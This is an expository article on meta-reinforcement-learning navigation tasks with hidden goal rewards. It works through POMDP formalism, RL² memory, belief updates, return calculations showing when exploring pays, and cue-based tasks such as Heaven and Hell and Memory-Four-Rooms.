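# Navigation tasks with hidden goal rewards: testing whether an agent remembers which outcome was good

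## Background: small windows, hidden goal values and memory

Navigation tasks with hidden goal rewards are small test problems in which an artificial agent has to find out which of several places is worth going to and remember this until it can use it. In a simple case, a nine-by-nine grid contains one red goal and one blue goal. The agent moves one cell at a time and sees only the three-by-three square of cells centred on itself. Before the agent starts, the program that runs the grid picks one of the two colours at random, with equal probability. Every arrival at the goal of that colour gives a reward of +1, and every arrival at the other goal gives −1. The choice doesn't change how the goals look. After fifty steps, the program returns the agent to its starting cell and moves the two goals to new places, but each colour keeps its reward. After several such rounds, the program picks a colour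 at random again.

The agent chooses the moves, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses them, usually a neural network that turns what the agent has seen into a probability for each move. The reward is the number the agent receives from the grid at each step, which here is mostly zero. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights by trial and error so that the policy collects more reward. The three-by-three square is the observation window, and the reward a goal gives is its goal value. One run of fifty steps is an episode. One coin toss fixes a task, and all the episodes on that task make up an episode series. *RL²* by Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) calls an episode series a "trial", while *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* by Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) calls it either a "trial" or a "lifetime".

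### The scene as a POMDP

The standard model of acting on incomplete observations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The usual reference in artificial intelligence is Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, which brought techniques for such problems over from operations research. A POMDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, P, P₀, R, Ω, O, γ⟩, and every symbol has a counterpart in the red and blue grid:

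- S is the set of states, each a complete description of the situation. A state lists the agent's cell, the cells of the two goals and the result of the coin toss. Leaving out the step counter, that makes 81 × 81 × 80 × 2 states, a little over a million.
- A is the set of actions: one step up, down, left or right.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Moves shift the agent, but no move turns the coin over.
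- P₀ is the distribution of starting states. It covers the coin toss and the placing of the goals.
- R is the reward function, which depends on where the agent arrives and on the coin.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, that is, everything a three-by-three window can contain.
- O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observation o once action a has led to s′. Here it is a fixed rule: cut out the nine cells around the agent.
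- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value.

The best policy maximizes the expected sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The policy never receives the state, so it has to choose each action based on the history of observations and actions so far.

The agent in this scene lacks two different pieces of information. We can write the state as a pair (x, w), where x is all the positions and w is the coin toss. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) splits the state this way and keeps w fixed for as long as the agent acts. The small window hides most of x, including a goal in the far corner, but the agent can walk over and look. A window of seventeen by seventeen cells would show all of x from anywhere on the grid, but it would still hide w, because the rule O produces the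 same picture on heads and on tails. The agent therefore cannot learn what a goal is worth by looking at it.

A goal's position and its value also last for different lengths of time. The program moves the goals at every new episode, so the red goal's old position is no longer useful, but it still helps the agent a great deal to remember that red was good. Beck and colleagues mention the term "meta-POMDP" for problems like this, in which only part of the hidden state stays constant through a series of episodes.

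### Memory states

An agent that acts on the current observation alone must behave in the same way whenever its window looks the same. When it is next to the red goal, it steps onto the goal with the same probability whatever happened there ten steps earlier. Experimenters train such an agent as a memory-free baseline. To do better, an agent has to carry information from step to step. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) write this memory state as mₜ = f(hₜ), a learned summary of the history hₜ, and let the policy choose its action from mₜ. In a recurrent network, the memory state is a fixed-length list of numbers. The network merges the old list with the new observation at each step, and in the common LSTM (long short-term memory) design, learned gates control how much of the old content is kept.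 A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, works from a stored record of many earlier steps and recomputes at each step which of them to use. The record can reach far back, but the transformer has no built-in way to delete an entry that has become false.

Tasks differ in how far back the agent must remember. Shchendrigin and colleagues measure this distance as ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1, where the informative event begins at step t_e and lasts Δt steps, and the agent makes the decision that depends on it at step t_r. If the agent touches the red goal for one step at step 12 and must choose between the colours at step 40, then ξ = 40 − 12 − 1 + 1 = 28. They call an environment memory-intensive when its shortest such distance exceeds 1.

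### Meta-reinforcement learning and RL²

If the coin always came up heads, ordinary reinforcement learning would store a preference for red in the weights. With a fresh toss for every task, no fixed preference works, and the weights have to encode a way to find out which goal is good. Meta-reinforcement learning trains for this by drawing many tasks from a distribution and rewarding the agent for how well it does on each one after (or while) adapting to it. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish gradient-based methods from memory-based ones. The best-known gradient-based method, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), looks for starting weights that can be adapted well to a new task with one or a few ordinary training updates. RL², the landmark memory-based method, keeps the weights fixed after training and adapts to new tasks entirely through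 the memory state of a recurrent network.

In the red and blue grid, RL² would begin with the program tossing the coin and clearing the memory state. At every step the network receives the contents of the window, its last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It combines these with the old memory state to compute a new one, which it uses to choose a move. When an episode ends, the agent goes back to its starting cell, but the memory state is kept until the program tosses the coin again. Meanwhile an ordinary training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the whole series, so an early visit to the wrong goal can be worthwhile if it leads to more reward later. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the result as a learning rule that the agent has acquired implicitly and that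 runs through updates to its memory. In a variant of the objective, the first K episodes of a series do not count. Beck and colleagues point out that this free period encourages risk-taking. With K = 1, stepping on the wrong colour in the first episode does not reduce the reward that counts.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on five-by-five mazes seen in first person. The agent had two episodes in each maze, with the target in the same place both times. On mazes not used in training, successful episodes took an average of 52.4 steps the first time and 39.1 the second. The second path was no longer than the first in 91.7% of these mazes, but in only 71.4% of nine-by-nine mazes. Sometimes the agent found the target in the first episode and then searched for it again in the second. These figures come from the best of several training runs whose results varied widely, so a typical run would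 do worse. They also concern only memory for places, because the target was always a red block worth +1 and only its location was unknown.

In *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) ran a test closer to goal values. They gave an RL² agent two levers, one of which always paid 1 and the other always 0, with ten pulls per series. This is the red and blue grid without the walking. The agent averaged 9.5, the expected score for a blind guess followed by nine correct choices. Alver and Precup then trained a second agent whose memory they wiped after every pull, and told it from the second pull onwards which task it was in. It learned at a similar pace and ended up behaving the same way.

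They conclude that the memory state serves as a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden facts given everything observed so far. The comparison supports a slightly weaker claim, that the state needs to carry only the identity of the task here. With only two tasks and rewards that always reveal which one it is, a belief would go from even odds to certainty after a single pull, so the experiment cannot distinguish a probability distribution from a simple record of the answer.

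### Who sees the reward

The phrase "the agent receives a reward" does not specify which part of the agent receives it. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent as a learning system that takes in an observation and a reward at each step. Such a system contains a policy, which picks the moves, and a training algorithm, which changes the policy's weights. The training algorithm needs the reward. In the policy-gradient method, for instance, it shifts the weights along the sum over t of ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)·Rₜ, where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the move it made and Rₜ is the discounted reward from step t onwards. Moves that came before a high reward become more probable. The algorithm uses Rₜ to update the weights, so the policy network does not need it as an input.

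This resolves an apparent contradiction in the literature. According to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the traditional assumption is that the agent always observes its rewards and that only states can be partly hidden. Beck and colleagues remark that in meta-reinforcement learning, unlike in other POMDPs, the observation includes the last reward. Both statements are correct because the first is about the learning system and the second is about the policy's input.

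The idea of using rewards to infer hidden states predates meta-reinforcement learning with neural networks. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, observed that beliefs were usually computed without rewards, and argued that rewards can help distinguish hidden states. Humplik and colleagues call letting the policy depend on past rewards a "subtle, yet important" generalization.

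In the red and blue grid, the agent can tell which goal is good only if the network receives the reward as an input. Without that input, suppose the agent steps onto the red goal. The reward is +1 on heads and −1 on tails, but the window shows the same nine cells either way. The network therefore gets the same input and reaches the same memory state, and its next moves have the same probabilities. This holds for the rest of the series, so the agent's arrivals earn zero reward on average, whatever it does. Although the training algorithm receives every reward, even millions of episodes can't raise that average, because no setting of the weights can make the policy respond to a difference that is missing from its input.

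In some settings, even the training algorithm doesn't see the rewards. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an unsupervised form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which the agent trains on interaction without rewards and receives them only at test time. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) studies the monitored Markov decision process, in which the environment gives a reward that the learner may be unable to see. In its example, a corridor has a small coin at the near end, a large coin at the far end and a button. Pushing the button incurs a penalty but makes the coin rewards visible. If the agent doesn't push it, the coins still give rewards, but the learner sees a blank instead of a number.

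The best policy is to fetch the large coin and never push the button, but the learner has to push it at some point to discover this. Many exploration methods assume that anything untried is good until experience shows otherwise. They fail here because a blank reward gives the learner no evidence against that assumption, so it keeps going back to the small coin because it is closer.

### Three ways for goal values to reach the agent

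Designers of these tasks have used three arrangements to give the policy information about a goal's value during ordinary training.

A cue can show the agent which goal is good before it reaches any goal. For example, a beacon beside the starting cell can shine in the colour of the good goal. The rule O then depends on the coin, but only in the few cells from which the beacon is visible. The T-Maze, a classic memory test, uses a similar cue, with a signal at the start of a corridor that shows which way to turn at the end. The agent needs no reward input and doesn't have to step on a bad goal to learn which one is good. The difficulty is remembering the cue until it has to choose. If the beacon is still inside the window at that point, the memory-free baseline can solve the task too.

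Alternatively, the agent can learn a goal's value by touching it, either through a reward input, as in RL², or through a visible effect. If the agent has learned in training that exactly one goal is rewarded, a reward of zero can be as informative as a reward of one. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) uses a visible effect in Goal Cycle, a grid whose goals all look alike and give rewards only in a certain order. Each agent's colour shifts from red to blue as it collects rewards and jumps back to red at a penalty. Visible effects can also be unplanned. If only the good goal ends the episode, the agent returns to its starting cell only after touching that goal, which is as informative as the reward. Removing the reward input from such a grid therefore doesn't remove the information. Unlike an agent given a cue, one that learns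 by contact makes its first visit blind and receives −1 half of the time.

The third possibility is that the episode never reveals the value, or reveals it too late. If the episode ends at the first contact with either goal, for example, anything the agent learns from that contact comes after its choice. The agent then needs knowledge from outside the episode, which can come from earlier episodes on the same task if the memory state survives the reset, as it does in RL².

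It can also come from changes to the weights. The policy of Zheng and colleagues acts on the current state alone and starts each lifetime (their word for a whole training run, 200 episodes in one of their grids) from random weights. A separate recurrent network reads the full history across episodes and produces an artificial reward that is used to train the policy's weights. After enough updates, the policy heads for the right place as though it remembered, although it has no memory state. Zheng and colleagues note that this route is slow, because the policy has to learn from the artificial reward before its behaviour reflects what the recurrent network has picked up.

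The information can also come from another agent. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) uses GoalCycle3D, a three-dimensional relative of Goal Cycle. The program gives an expert the correct order. The agent can follow the expert, and then has to repeat the route after the expert has gone.

"Unobservable reward" is therefore a poor description of a task unless its author says which arrangement applies. The phrase fits an RL² agent that has not yet touched a goal, a policy without reward input in a grid with a beacon, the same policy in a grid without any clue, and the learner in the corridor with the button.

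A chance-level score means something different in each task. The RL² agent may have failed to explore, or it may have explored and forgotten what it found. In the task with a beacon, the agent probably ignored the signal or forgot it on the way. In the grid without any clue, even the best possible policy would score at chance, so the score is not evidence about memory.

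## A two-goal grid worked by hand: why exploring pays only if the agent remembers

A few changes make the red and blue grid small enough to solve by hand. The good goal still gives a reward of 1, but the other now gives a penalty of p (a reward of −p). An agent that reaches neither goal before time runs out gets 0. An episode ends as soon as the agent touches either goal, so a series of K episodes on the same task allows at most K visits. The policy receives the reward as an input. We assume for now that the agent can walk straight to whichever goal it picks.

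### Returns with and without memory

A memory-free agent picks the good colour half the time, whether it chooses at random or always goes to red, because the coin is fair. On average, each visit is worth (1 − p)/2 and the whole series K(1 − p)/2.

An agent that remembers makes the same blind first visit, also worth (1 − p)/2 on average. That visit reveals which colour is good, so the agent collects 1 on each of the other K − 1 visits. Its average return is (1 − p)/2 + (K − 1), or K − (1 + p)/2. With K = 10 and p = 0 this is 9.5, the score that Alver and Precup's agent reached with its two levers.

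The difference between the two returns is (K − 1)(1 + p)/2, which is zero for a single visit and grows without limit as K or p grows. But hiding part of the state does not guarantee that a task tests memory. Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, acknowledge that memory-free policies can do arbitrarily badly on specially constructed problems, but they found that the best such policies perform reasonably well on a wide range of standard instances.

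### The belief after one visit

Let b be the agent's belief that red is good, which starts at 1/2. To update a belief about a hidden task, Humplik and colleagues multiply the old probability of each task by the probability that this task would produce what the agent has just received, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. If the agent steps on red and receives reward r, the new belief is

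b′ = b · P(r | red good) / [b · P(r | red good) + (1 − b) · P(r | blue good)].

A reward of +1 has probability 1 if red is good and 0 if blue is, so b rises from 1/2 to 1. A reward of −p lowers b to 0. An empty cell gives a reward of 0 in either case, so the two probabilities cancel and b does not change.

At belief b, a visit to red is worth b − (1 − b)p on average, which is positive only if b exceeds p/(1 + p). For p = 3, the break-even belief is 3/4, so an agent with one visit left and a belief between 1/4 and 3/4 does best to avoid both goals. If more visits remain, a blind visit also gives the agent information it can use later. Kaelbling and colleagues state the general condition that reducing uncertainty is worthwhile only when the information is worth more than the reward given up to get it. Here the blind visit loses (p − 1)/2 on average and makes each of the K − 1 later visits worth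 1, so an agent with perfect memory should explore whenever p is below 2K − 1. For K = 10 and p = 3, it loses 1 on average on the blind visit and gains 9 over the later ones.

The belief takes three values in this grid (1/2, 0 and 1), but one bit of memory is enough to play perfectly. The bit stores a colour, initially red. The agent goes to the stored colour, keeps the bit after a reward of 1 and flips it after a penalty. The bit doesn't distinguish an initial guess of red from knowledge that red is good, but going to red is the right move in both cases. Humplik and colleagues argue more generally that many tasks don't require the full belief for optimal behaviour.

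One bit is no longer enough when the rewards are noisy. Geiger, Eloy and Wyart (2021), in *How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP*, studied a problem closely related to the two-goal grid, in which the agent pulls one of two levers. The good lever gives +1 with probability (1 + μ)/2 and −1 otherwise, and the bad one reverses these odds. With μ = 0.5, one win raises the agent's belief that the lever it pulled is the good one from 1/2 to 3/4, a second win in a row on that lever raises it to 9/10, and no number of wins raises it to 1.

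More memory then means fewer mistakes. Geiger and colleagues describe a policy whose M memory states represent levels of confidence in the current lever. The agent moves up a level after a win, moves down after a loss, and switches levers when it loses at the lowest level. Over a very long series of pulls, it chooses the worse lever with probability α²ᴹ⁻¹/(1 + α²ᴹ⁻¹), where α = (1 − μ)/(1 + μ). For μ = 0.5, that is one pull in 28 with two memory states and one in 2,188 with four.

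### How good the memory has to be

So far the agent has remembered either everything or nothing. Now let it choose the good goal with probability q on each visit after the first. Its average return becomes

(1 − p)/2 + (K − 1)(q − (1 − q)p).

At q = 1/2 this is the memory-free agent and at q = 1 the perfect one. Over ten visits, the returns are:

| Recall q | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
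| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | −10.0 |
| 0.7 | 6.8 | 3.6 | −2.8 |
| 0.8 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| 1.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

In the last column the return is 36q − 28, which is better than the 0 from staying away only if q exceeds 7/9. An agent that remembers the first outcome with probability m and otherwise guesses has q = (1 + m)/2, so exploring pays only if m exceeds 5/9.

For any p and any K above 1, the threshold is

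q > p/(1 + p) + (p − 1)/(2(K − 1)(1 + p)).

The first term is the break-even belief from before, 3/4 for p = 3. The second term is the expected loss on the blind visit, spread over the later visits, and it adds 1/36 when K = 10. A longer series shrinks only the second term, so an agent with a recall of 0.74 and a penalty of 3 loses reward on average even over a thousand visits.

The table also shows why a score can be a poor measure of memory. At p = 3, an agent with some memory (q = 0.7) earns −2.8, while an agent that never moves earns 0.

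The threshold applies to an agent that acts on a wrong guess as readily as on a real memory. If the agent could tell when it had forgotten, it could skip those visits and earn −1 + 9m, which is positive when m exceeds 1/9. To do this, it would need a memory state for having forgotten that differs from the blank state at the start of the series. Otherwise, it would skip the first visit too.

### How training can teach avoidance

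An untrained network can't recall which goal was good, so its q is about 1/2. Suppose that at the start of each series it goes for the goals with probability v and otherwise stays away. With K = 10 and p = 3, its average return is v(36q − 28), and training adjusts v and q to raise this return. At q = 1/2, the factor 36q − 28 equals −10, so training lowers v. The gain from a small improvement in recall is proportional to v, so it shrinks too. Once v is close to 0, the agent hardly ever touches a goal, and its experience provides almost no evidence that remembering would help.

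The result depends on whether the agent learns recall or avoidance faster. If q passes 7/9 while the agent still visits the goals often, the bracket turns positive and both quantities rise. Avoidance is easier to learn because the same habit works on every task, whereas recall requires the network to store the outcome, keep it through dozens of uneventful steps and then use it to guide the next choice. When p is 1 or less, this competition doesn't arise, because even an agent without any memory loses nothing by visiting.

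Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, identified this trap and demonstrated it on trained agents. One of their tests was a bandit problem, a row of levers with unknown rewards. The first lever always gave 0.5 points. The others averaged 0 across tasks, but the best of them usually gave more than 0.5. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the first lever, which earned exactly 50 points in 100 pulls. Thompson sampling, a classic method that draws a guess from its belief and acts on it, averaged 123.3. When Norman and Clune cut the first lever's reward to 0, RL² did well, so the network could learn to explore, and the guaranteed reward had prevented this.

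Their Ray Maze is closer to the two-goal grid. The agent sees three reward locations but cannot tell their values by looking. Each has a 30% chance of being worth +1 and is otherwise worth −1, and only the first one the agent reaches in an episode counts. Visiting one without knowing its value therefore earns −0.4 on average. RL² and VariBAD, a method that learns an explicit belief about the task, turned on the spot in all five runs and scored exactly 0, where perfect play would earn at most 0.64. The same problem also affects agents in larger grids, including Goal Cycle and Dark Treasure Rooms.

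To solve this, Norman and Clune train two policies, one that only exploits what the agent has found out and one that only explores. The exploring policy gets credit when the exploiting policy does better afterwards, so the penalties it collects don't discourage it from exploring. Together the two earned 127.7 on the bandit and 0.47 in the maze. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) had described a similar circular problem, in which an agent can judge what exploration is worth only if it already exploits well, but can learn to exploit only from what exploration finds. That work also separates the two objectives, using a label for each task during training.

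*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) shows how memory affects an agent's performance when the agent can't reduce its training data by avoiding certain actions. Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the value of each action from a record of past actions, observations and rewards. All the training data came from random moves, so it didn't depend on the agent's learned preferences. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy that knows the answer gets 1. In a three-lever bandit, the agent scored 0.704 with a context of 1,024 tokens (the units in which the model reads its record) and −0.052 with 32. In a small grid with holes and a goal, it scored 0.670 with 1,024 tokens, 0.120 with 256 and about 0 with 64. The grid needs a longer context because each episode takes up more tokens.

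Rentschler and Roberts also varied the number of episodes the agent spent on each task, which corresponds to K. When the average fell from 30 to 1, the grid score dropped from 0.670 to −0.050, which fits the factor K − 1 in the value of memory. In the bandit, the agent explored even when training counted only the reward of the current episode. All the levers there look equally good at first, so trying one gives up no expected reward. In the two-goal grid with p = 3, an agent trained that way should stay away from the goals, since its first visit loses 1 on average.

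Even without a penalty, training may not find a good way to use memory. When Geiger and colleagues let their agent move freely among its M memory states and started from random policies, it learned very poorly, even though the ladder policy was available to it. A rigid memory that held only the last few pulls and rewards gave significantly better results. In *My Brain is Full*, Lusena, Li and colleagues (2013) found that three search methods were more likely to reach the best possible return when the policy had more memory states than it needed. One bit is the minimum for the two-goal grid, but a larger memory may be easier to train.

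### More than two goals

If the grid has N coloured goals and exactly one is good, identifying the good one takes log₂ N bits, or 3 bits for eight goals. An agent with memory tries each colour at most once. The good one is equally likely to come at any point in the order, so the agent needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average to find it. An agent without memory that picks uniformly at random succeeds with probability 1/N on each try, so it needs N tries on average.

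Memory therefore saves at most about half of the first search. It saves more on later visits, when an agent without memory has to search again. Suppose one of eight goals is good and the agent must reach it ten times. An agent with memory needs 4.5 tries on average to find it and 9 more to return to it, 13.5 in all, while an agent that has no memory and chooses at random needs 80.

Extra goals also reduce the expected reward from exploring. With N goals, K visits (K ≥ N) and a penalty of p for each wrong goal, an agent with perfect memory earns K − (1 + p)(N − 1)/2 on average. For eight goals, ten visits and p = 3, that is −4, so even an agent that never forgets should stay at home. Exploring becomes worthwhile only with more than 14 visits.

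The agent also needs only log₂ N bits during the search if it tries the colours in a fixed order, because it just has to remember the current candidate and move to the next one after a penalty. If it instead goes to the nearest untried goal, it has to remember which colours have already failed, which can take up to N bits.

In some problems, no ordering avoids this. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) studies agents that face one of several known environments without being told which. It constructs a family of problems with 2n environments in which every policy that is certain to succeed needs at least 2ⁿ memory states, because at a certain point the agent has to know exactly which environments are still possible. With 20 environments, that requires at least 10 bits of memory, whereas identifying a single environment takes only 5.

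### When no memory can help

A network without a reward input cannot learn which colour is good from stepping on it. The same reasoning extends to memories of any size, and to grids with chance events. Let w be the coin toss, x the positions and hₜ everything the policy has received and done up to step t. Suppose that the placing of the goals, the agent's movements and everything the policy receives have the same probabilities on heads and on tails. The probability of a complete run is then

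P₀(x₀) · O(o₀ | x₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ) · O(oₜ₊₁ | xₜ₊₁, aₜ).

No factor contains w. The policy π may use the entire history, but the history never includes w. Every history is therefore equally likely on heads and on tails, so the two probabilities cancel in the belief update and b stays at 1/2. Whichever goal the agent visits, and for whatever reason, that goal is good with probability 1/2, so the expected reward for the visit is (1 − p)/2. Over K visits, the agent can average at most K(1 − p)/2 in total if p is below 1, and at most 0 otherwise. A policy without memory reaches the first bound by always going to red and the second by staying away from both goals.

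Experimenters can use this limit as a check. If a trained agent reliably scores above it, something the agent receives must depend on the goal values, even if the designer believed nothing did.

The proof concerns the expected value of a visit, not how many visits the agent makes. When p is below 1, that value is slightly positive, so an agent can collect more reward by finding the goals faster, which takes a different kind of memory.

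### Remembering values and remembering places

The agent sees only a three-by-three window of the nine-by-nine grid, so it has to find the goal it has picked before it can walk to it. Most windows in the middle of the grid look the same. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a deterministic policy without memory tends to get stuck in loops in such places, and that adding randomness helps it break out.

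Random wandering is slow, however. Meyer and Rieger (2023), in *Non-Markovian and Collective Search Strategies*, review how long a searcher takes to find a randomly placed target on a lattice of V cells. A searcher that never enters a cell twice needs V/2 steps on average, while a blind random walk needs on the order of V ln V. With the best strategy, a searcher that remembers only its last step needs about V steps, one that remembers two needs 3V/4, and one that remembers three needs 2V/3. From this pattern, Meyer and Rieger conjecture that a searcher that remembers n steps needs (1 + 1/n)V/2. These results hold for large lattices whose edges wrap around, and for a searcher that sees only its own cell.

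The window shortens the search. An agent that starts one cell in from a corner can walk along the second, fifth and eighth rows and see all 81 cells in 24 moves, well within a fifty-step episode. If training has fixed this route in the weights, the agent only has to track how far it has gone. Otherwise, it must remember which cells it has already searched.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) shows such a record as an agent's belief about where the reward is. The agent moves through a ten-by-ten grid and sees only whether each of the four neighbouring cells is a wall. One cell contains a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 on each step the agent spends there, but the cell looks like any empty one. The agent knows the map and starts with its belief spread over every cell where the dispenser could be. Each step without a reward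 cuts the weight on the agent's current cell to about a quarter of its previous value, because the dispenser gives nothing one time in four, and the belief shifts towards cells the agent has not yet visited. The first reward concentrates the belief on a single cell. The agent updates its belief using Bayes' rule and a model it is given, so the example shows ideal record-keeping but not whether a network would learn it.

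In the red and blue grid, remembering the goals' values takes one bit for the whole series, while remembering their positions takes almost 13 bits in every episode, because there are 81 × 80 = 6,480 possible arrangements. In the return formulas, memory for values sets q, and memory for positions affects how many of the K possible visits the agent makes before time runs out.

An agent can get a low total because it forgot which goal was good or because it forgot where that goal was, and its path usually shows which. If it forgot which goal was good, it steps on the wrong one, whereas an agent that forgot the location avoids the wrong goal but keeps searching areas it has already covered.

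## Beacons and exits: tasks in which a cue tells which goal is good

With a cue, the agent doesn't have to make the risky first visit that the two-goal grid requires. In many tasks, however, it has to walk to the cue before it can head for a goal.

### Heaven and Hell

The classic example comes from planning research. Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, credit it to *Solving Large POMDPs using Real Time Dynamic Programming* by Geffner and Bonet (1998). In Baisero and Amato's version, a corridor splits at a fork. One branch ends in heaven, worth +1, another ends in hell, worth −1, and a third ends at a priest who knows which is which. The agent observes its own position everywhere except at the priest, where it observes the location of heaven instead.

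The smaller of the two layouts has 28 states (14 positions times two possible locations of heaven) and 15 observations (13 positions and the priest's two possible answers). The agent can see its position, x, at almost every step and lacks only w, the location of heaven. It never has to search for anything, so the task mainly tests memory for goal values.

An agent that walks straight to an exit earns 0 on average, while one that visits the priest first and remembers the answer always reaches heaven. The route through the priest takes about twenty steps, so with the discount factor of 0.99 that Baisero and Amato use, reaching heaven gives a discounted return of about 0.82.

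A deterministic policy needs three memory states here, whereas one bit was enough for the two-goal grid. The agent starts between the priest and the exits, so it passes its starting cell again on the way back from the priest. In that cell, it must walk towards the priest if it has not asked yet, and otherwise towards the fork while remembering "left" or "right".

Geffner and Bonet's planner receives a complete model of the task and computes the belief after every step, so it doesn't have to learn to remember. It treats each belief as a state in a fully observable problem and improves its estimate of a belief's value whenever it reaches that belief. It computes its first estimates by assuming that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step.

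On that assumption, the agent gains nothing by visiting the priest. At the fork, entering an exit is worth 0 on average, while waiting seems to be worth almost 1 because the agent expects to know a moment later which exit is good. A planner that relied on the shortcut alone would stay near the fork forever. Geffner and Bonet list such loops among the shortcut's known weaknesses. They found that it usually gives their planner a good start, but not in problems where the agent has to gather information.

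### One episode in Memory-Four-Rooms

Memory-Four-Rooms, from the Gym-Gridverse library of grid tasks, adds a small observation window to the same problem. Walls divide a grid of 7×7 or 9×9 cells into four rooms. The grid contains two exits of different colours and a beacon in the colour of the good exit. The program randomizes all positions and colours for every episode. The agent sees a window of 2×3 cells that turns with it, and walls block its view. It never receives its coordinates, so it also has to keep track of where it is and which way it is facing.

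The good exit gives a reward of +5, the bad one −5, and every step −0.05. In Baisero and Amato's experiments, an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so an agent that avoids both exits gets a total of −5, the same as for entering the bad one straight away. Staying away from the goals had no penalty in the two-goal grid, but here even an agent without memory should walk to an exit and risk picking the bad one.

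Suppose that the good colour is blue and an episode in the smaller grid goes as follows:

| Step | What comes into view | What the agent has to store from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floor and walls of the south-west room | Its own movements |
| 4 | A blue exit, directly ahead | The exit's colour and place |
| 10 | A red exit in the south-east room | Colours and places of both exits |
| 17 | A blue beacon in the north-east room | That blue is good, and where the blue exit is |
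| 21 | The red exit again, on the way back | The same |
| 27 | The blue exit again | That blue is good |
| 28 | The agent enters the blue exit | Nothing |

At step 4 the agent could have entered the blue exit at once. This would have earned 4.8 in this episode, but an agent that always does this loses 5.2 half of the time and averages −0.2. Searching for the beacon first earns 5 − 28 × 0.05 = 3.6 if the agent remembers the colour. If it enters the good exit with probability q after searching, it averages 5(2q − 1) − 1.4, which is better than −0.2 only if q exceeds 0.62.

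For an untrained network, a deliberate search would lower the average from −0.2 to −1.4, so early training favours taking the nearest exit over looking for the beacon. This is a milder version of the problem in the two-goal grid. However, an agent wandering through a small grid like this one will often see the beacon by accident, and these episodes provide some training signal for remembering the colour.

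### Memory length and credit assignment length

The agent in this episode has to remember the beacon, and the training algorithm has to learn that finding it was worthwhile. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a separate length for each difficulty.

The memory length of a policy is the smallest n for which its choice of action depends only on the last n observations and the actions taken between them. When the agent enters the exit at step 28, it relies on the colour it saw at step 17, which gives a length of 12, counting both steps. (The measure ξ of Shchendrigin and colleagues gives 11 if the beacon is in view for a single step.) The agent must remember the exit's location for longer, because it saw the exit at step 4 and still needs the location at step 26, just before the exit comes back into view. That gives a length of 23.

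The credit assignment length concerns rewards that lie ahead. At a given moment, it is the smallest n for which the best action brings a higher expected total over the next n rewards than any worse action. At step 28 the length is 1, because entering the exit pays immediately. At step 4, entering the blue exit blind brings −0.05 on average, whereas walking away costs 0.05 at every step and pays nothing until step 28. Only when the total covers all 25 rewards from step 4 to step 28 does the search come out ahead, at 3.75. (This counts the rewards of one episode. The formal definition takes the average over all the layouts that are still possible.)

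Ni and colleagues define a task's credit assignment length as the longest delay between an action and its benefit at any step of the best policy. In Heaven and Hell, the longest delay follows the first step towards the priest, which brings no reward until the agent enters heaven, so the credit assignment length is the entire episode. Measuring only from the final choice of exit to the reward would give a length of 1 and leave out the hardest thing to learn, which is to visit the priest first.

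The time limit doesn't determine either length. MiniGrid-Memory, another maze with a cue and two candidate goals, allows 1,445 steps in its 17×17 version, but Ni and colleagues estimate that both lengths are at most 51 because the best policy needs no more than three trips along the side of the maze. An agent can also shorten the memory it needs by using its own past actions. In Repeat First, a card task in which every action should match the first card, a memory length of 2 is enough because the agent can copy its last correct action.

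To separate memory from credit assignment, Ni and colleagues built two versions of the T-maze. In the first, the agent starts on the cue and loses reward whenever it falls behind a steady pace along the corridor, so each move affects reward immediately and the credit assignment length is 1. A transformer solved this version with memory lengths of up to 1,500, while an LSTM began to fail at 250. In the second, the cue is one step behind the starting cell, so the agent must first walk away from the goals, with no benefit until the end. Neither network solved this version at a length of 250.

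The transformer could remember over much longer distances and still reached the junction, so neither poor memory nor poor exploration explains its failure. Ni and colleagues attribute it to credit assignment. An agent that fails at Heaven and Hell may therefore have a good memory but never have learned to visit the priest.

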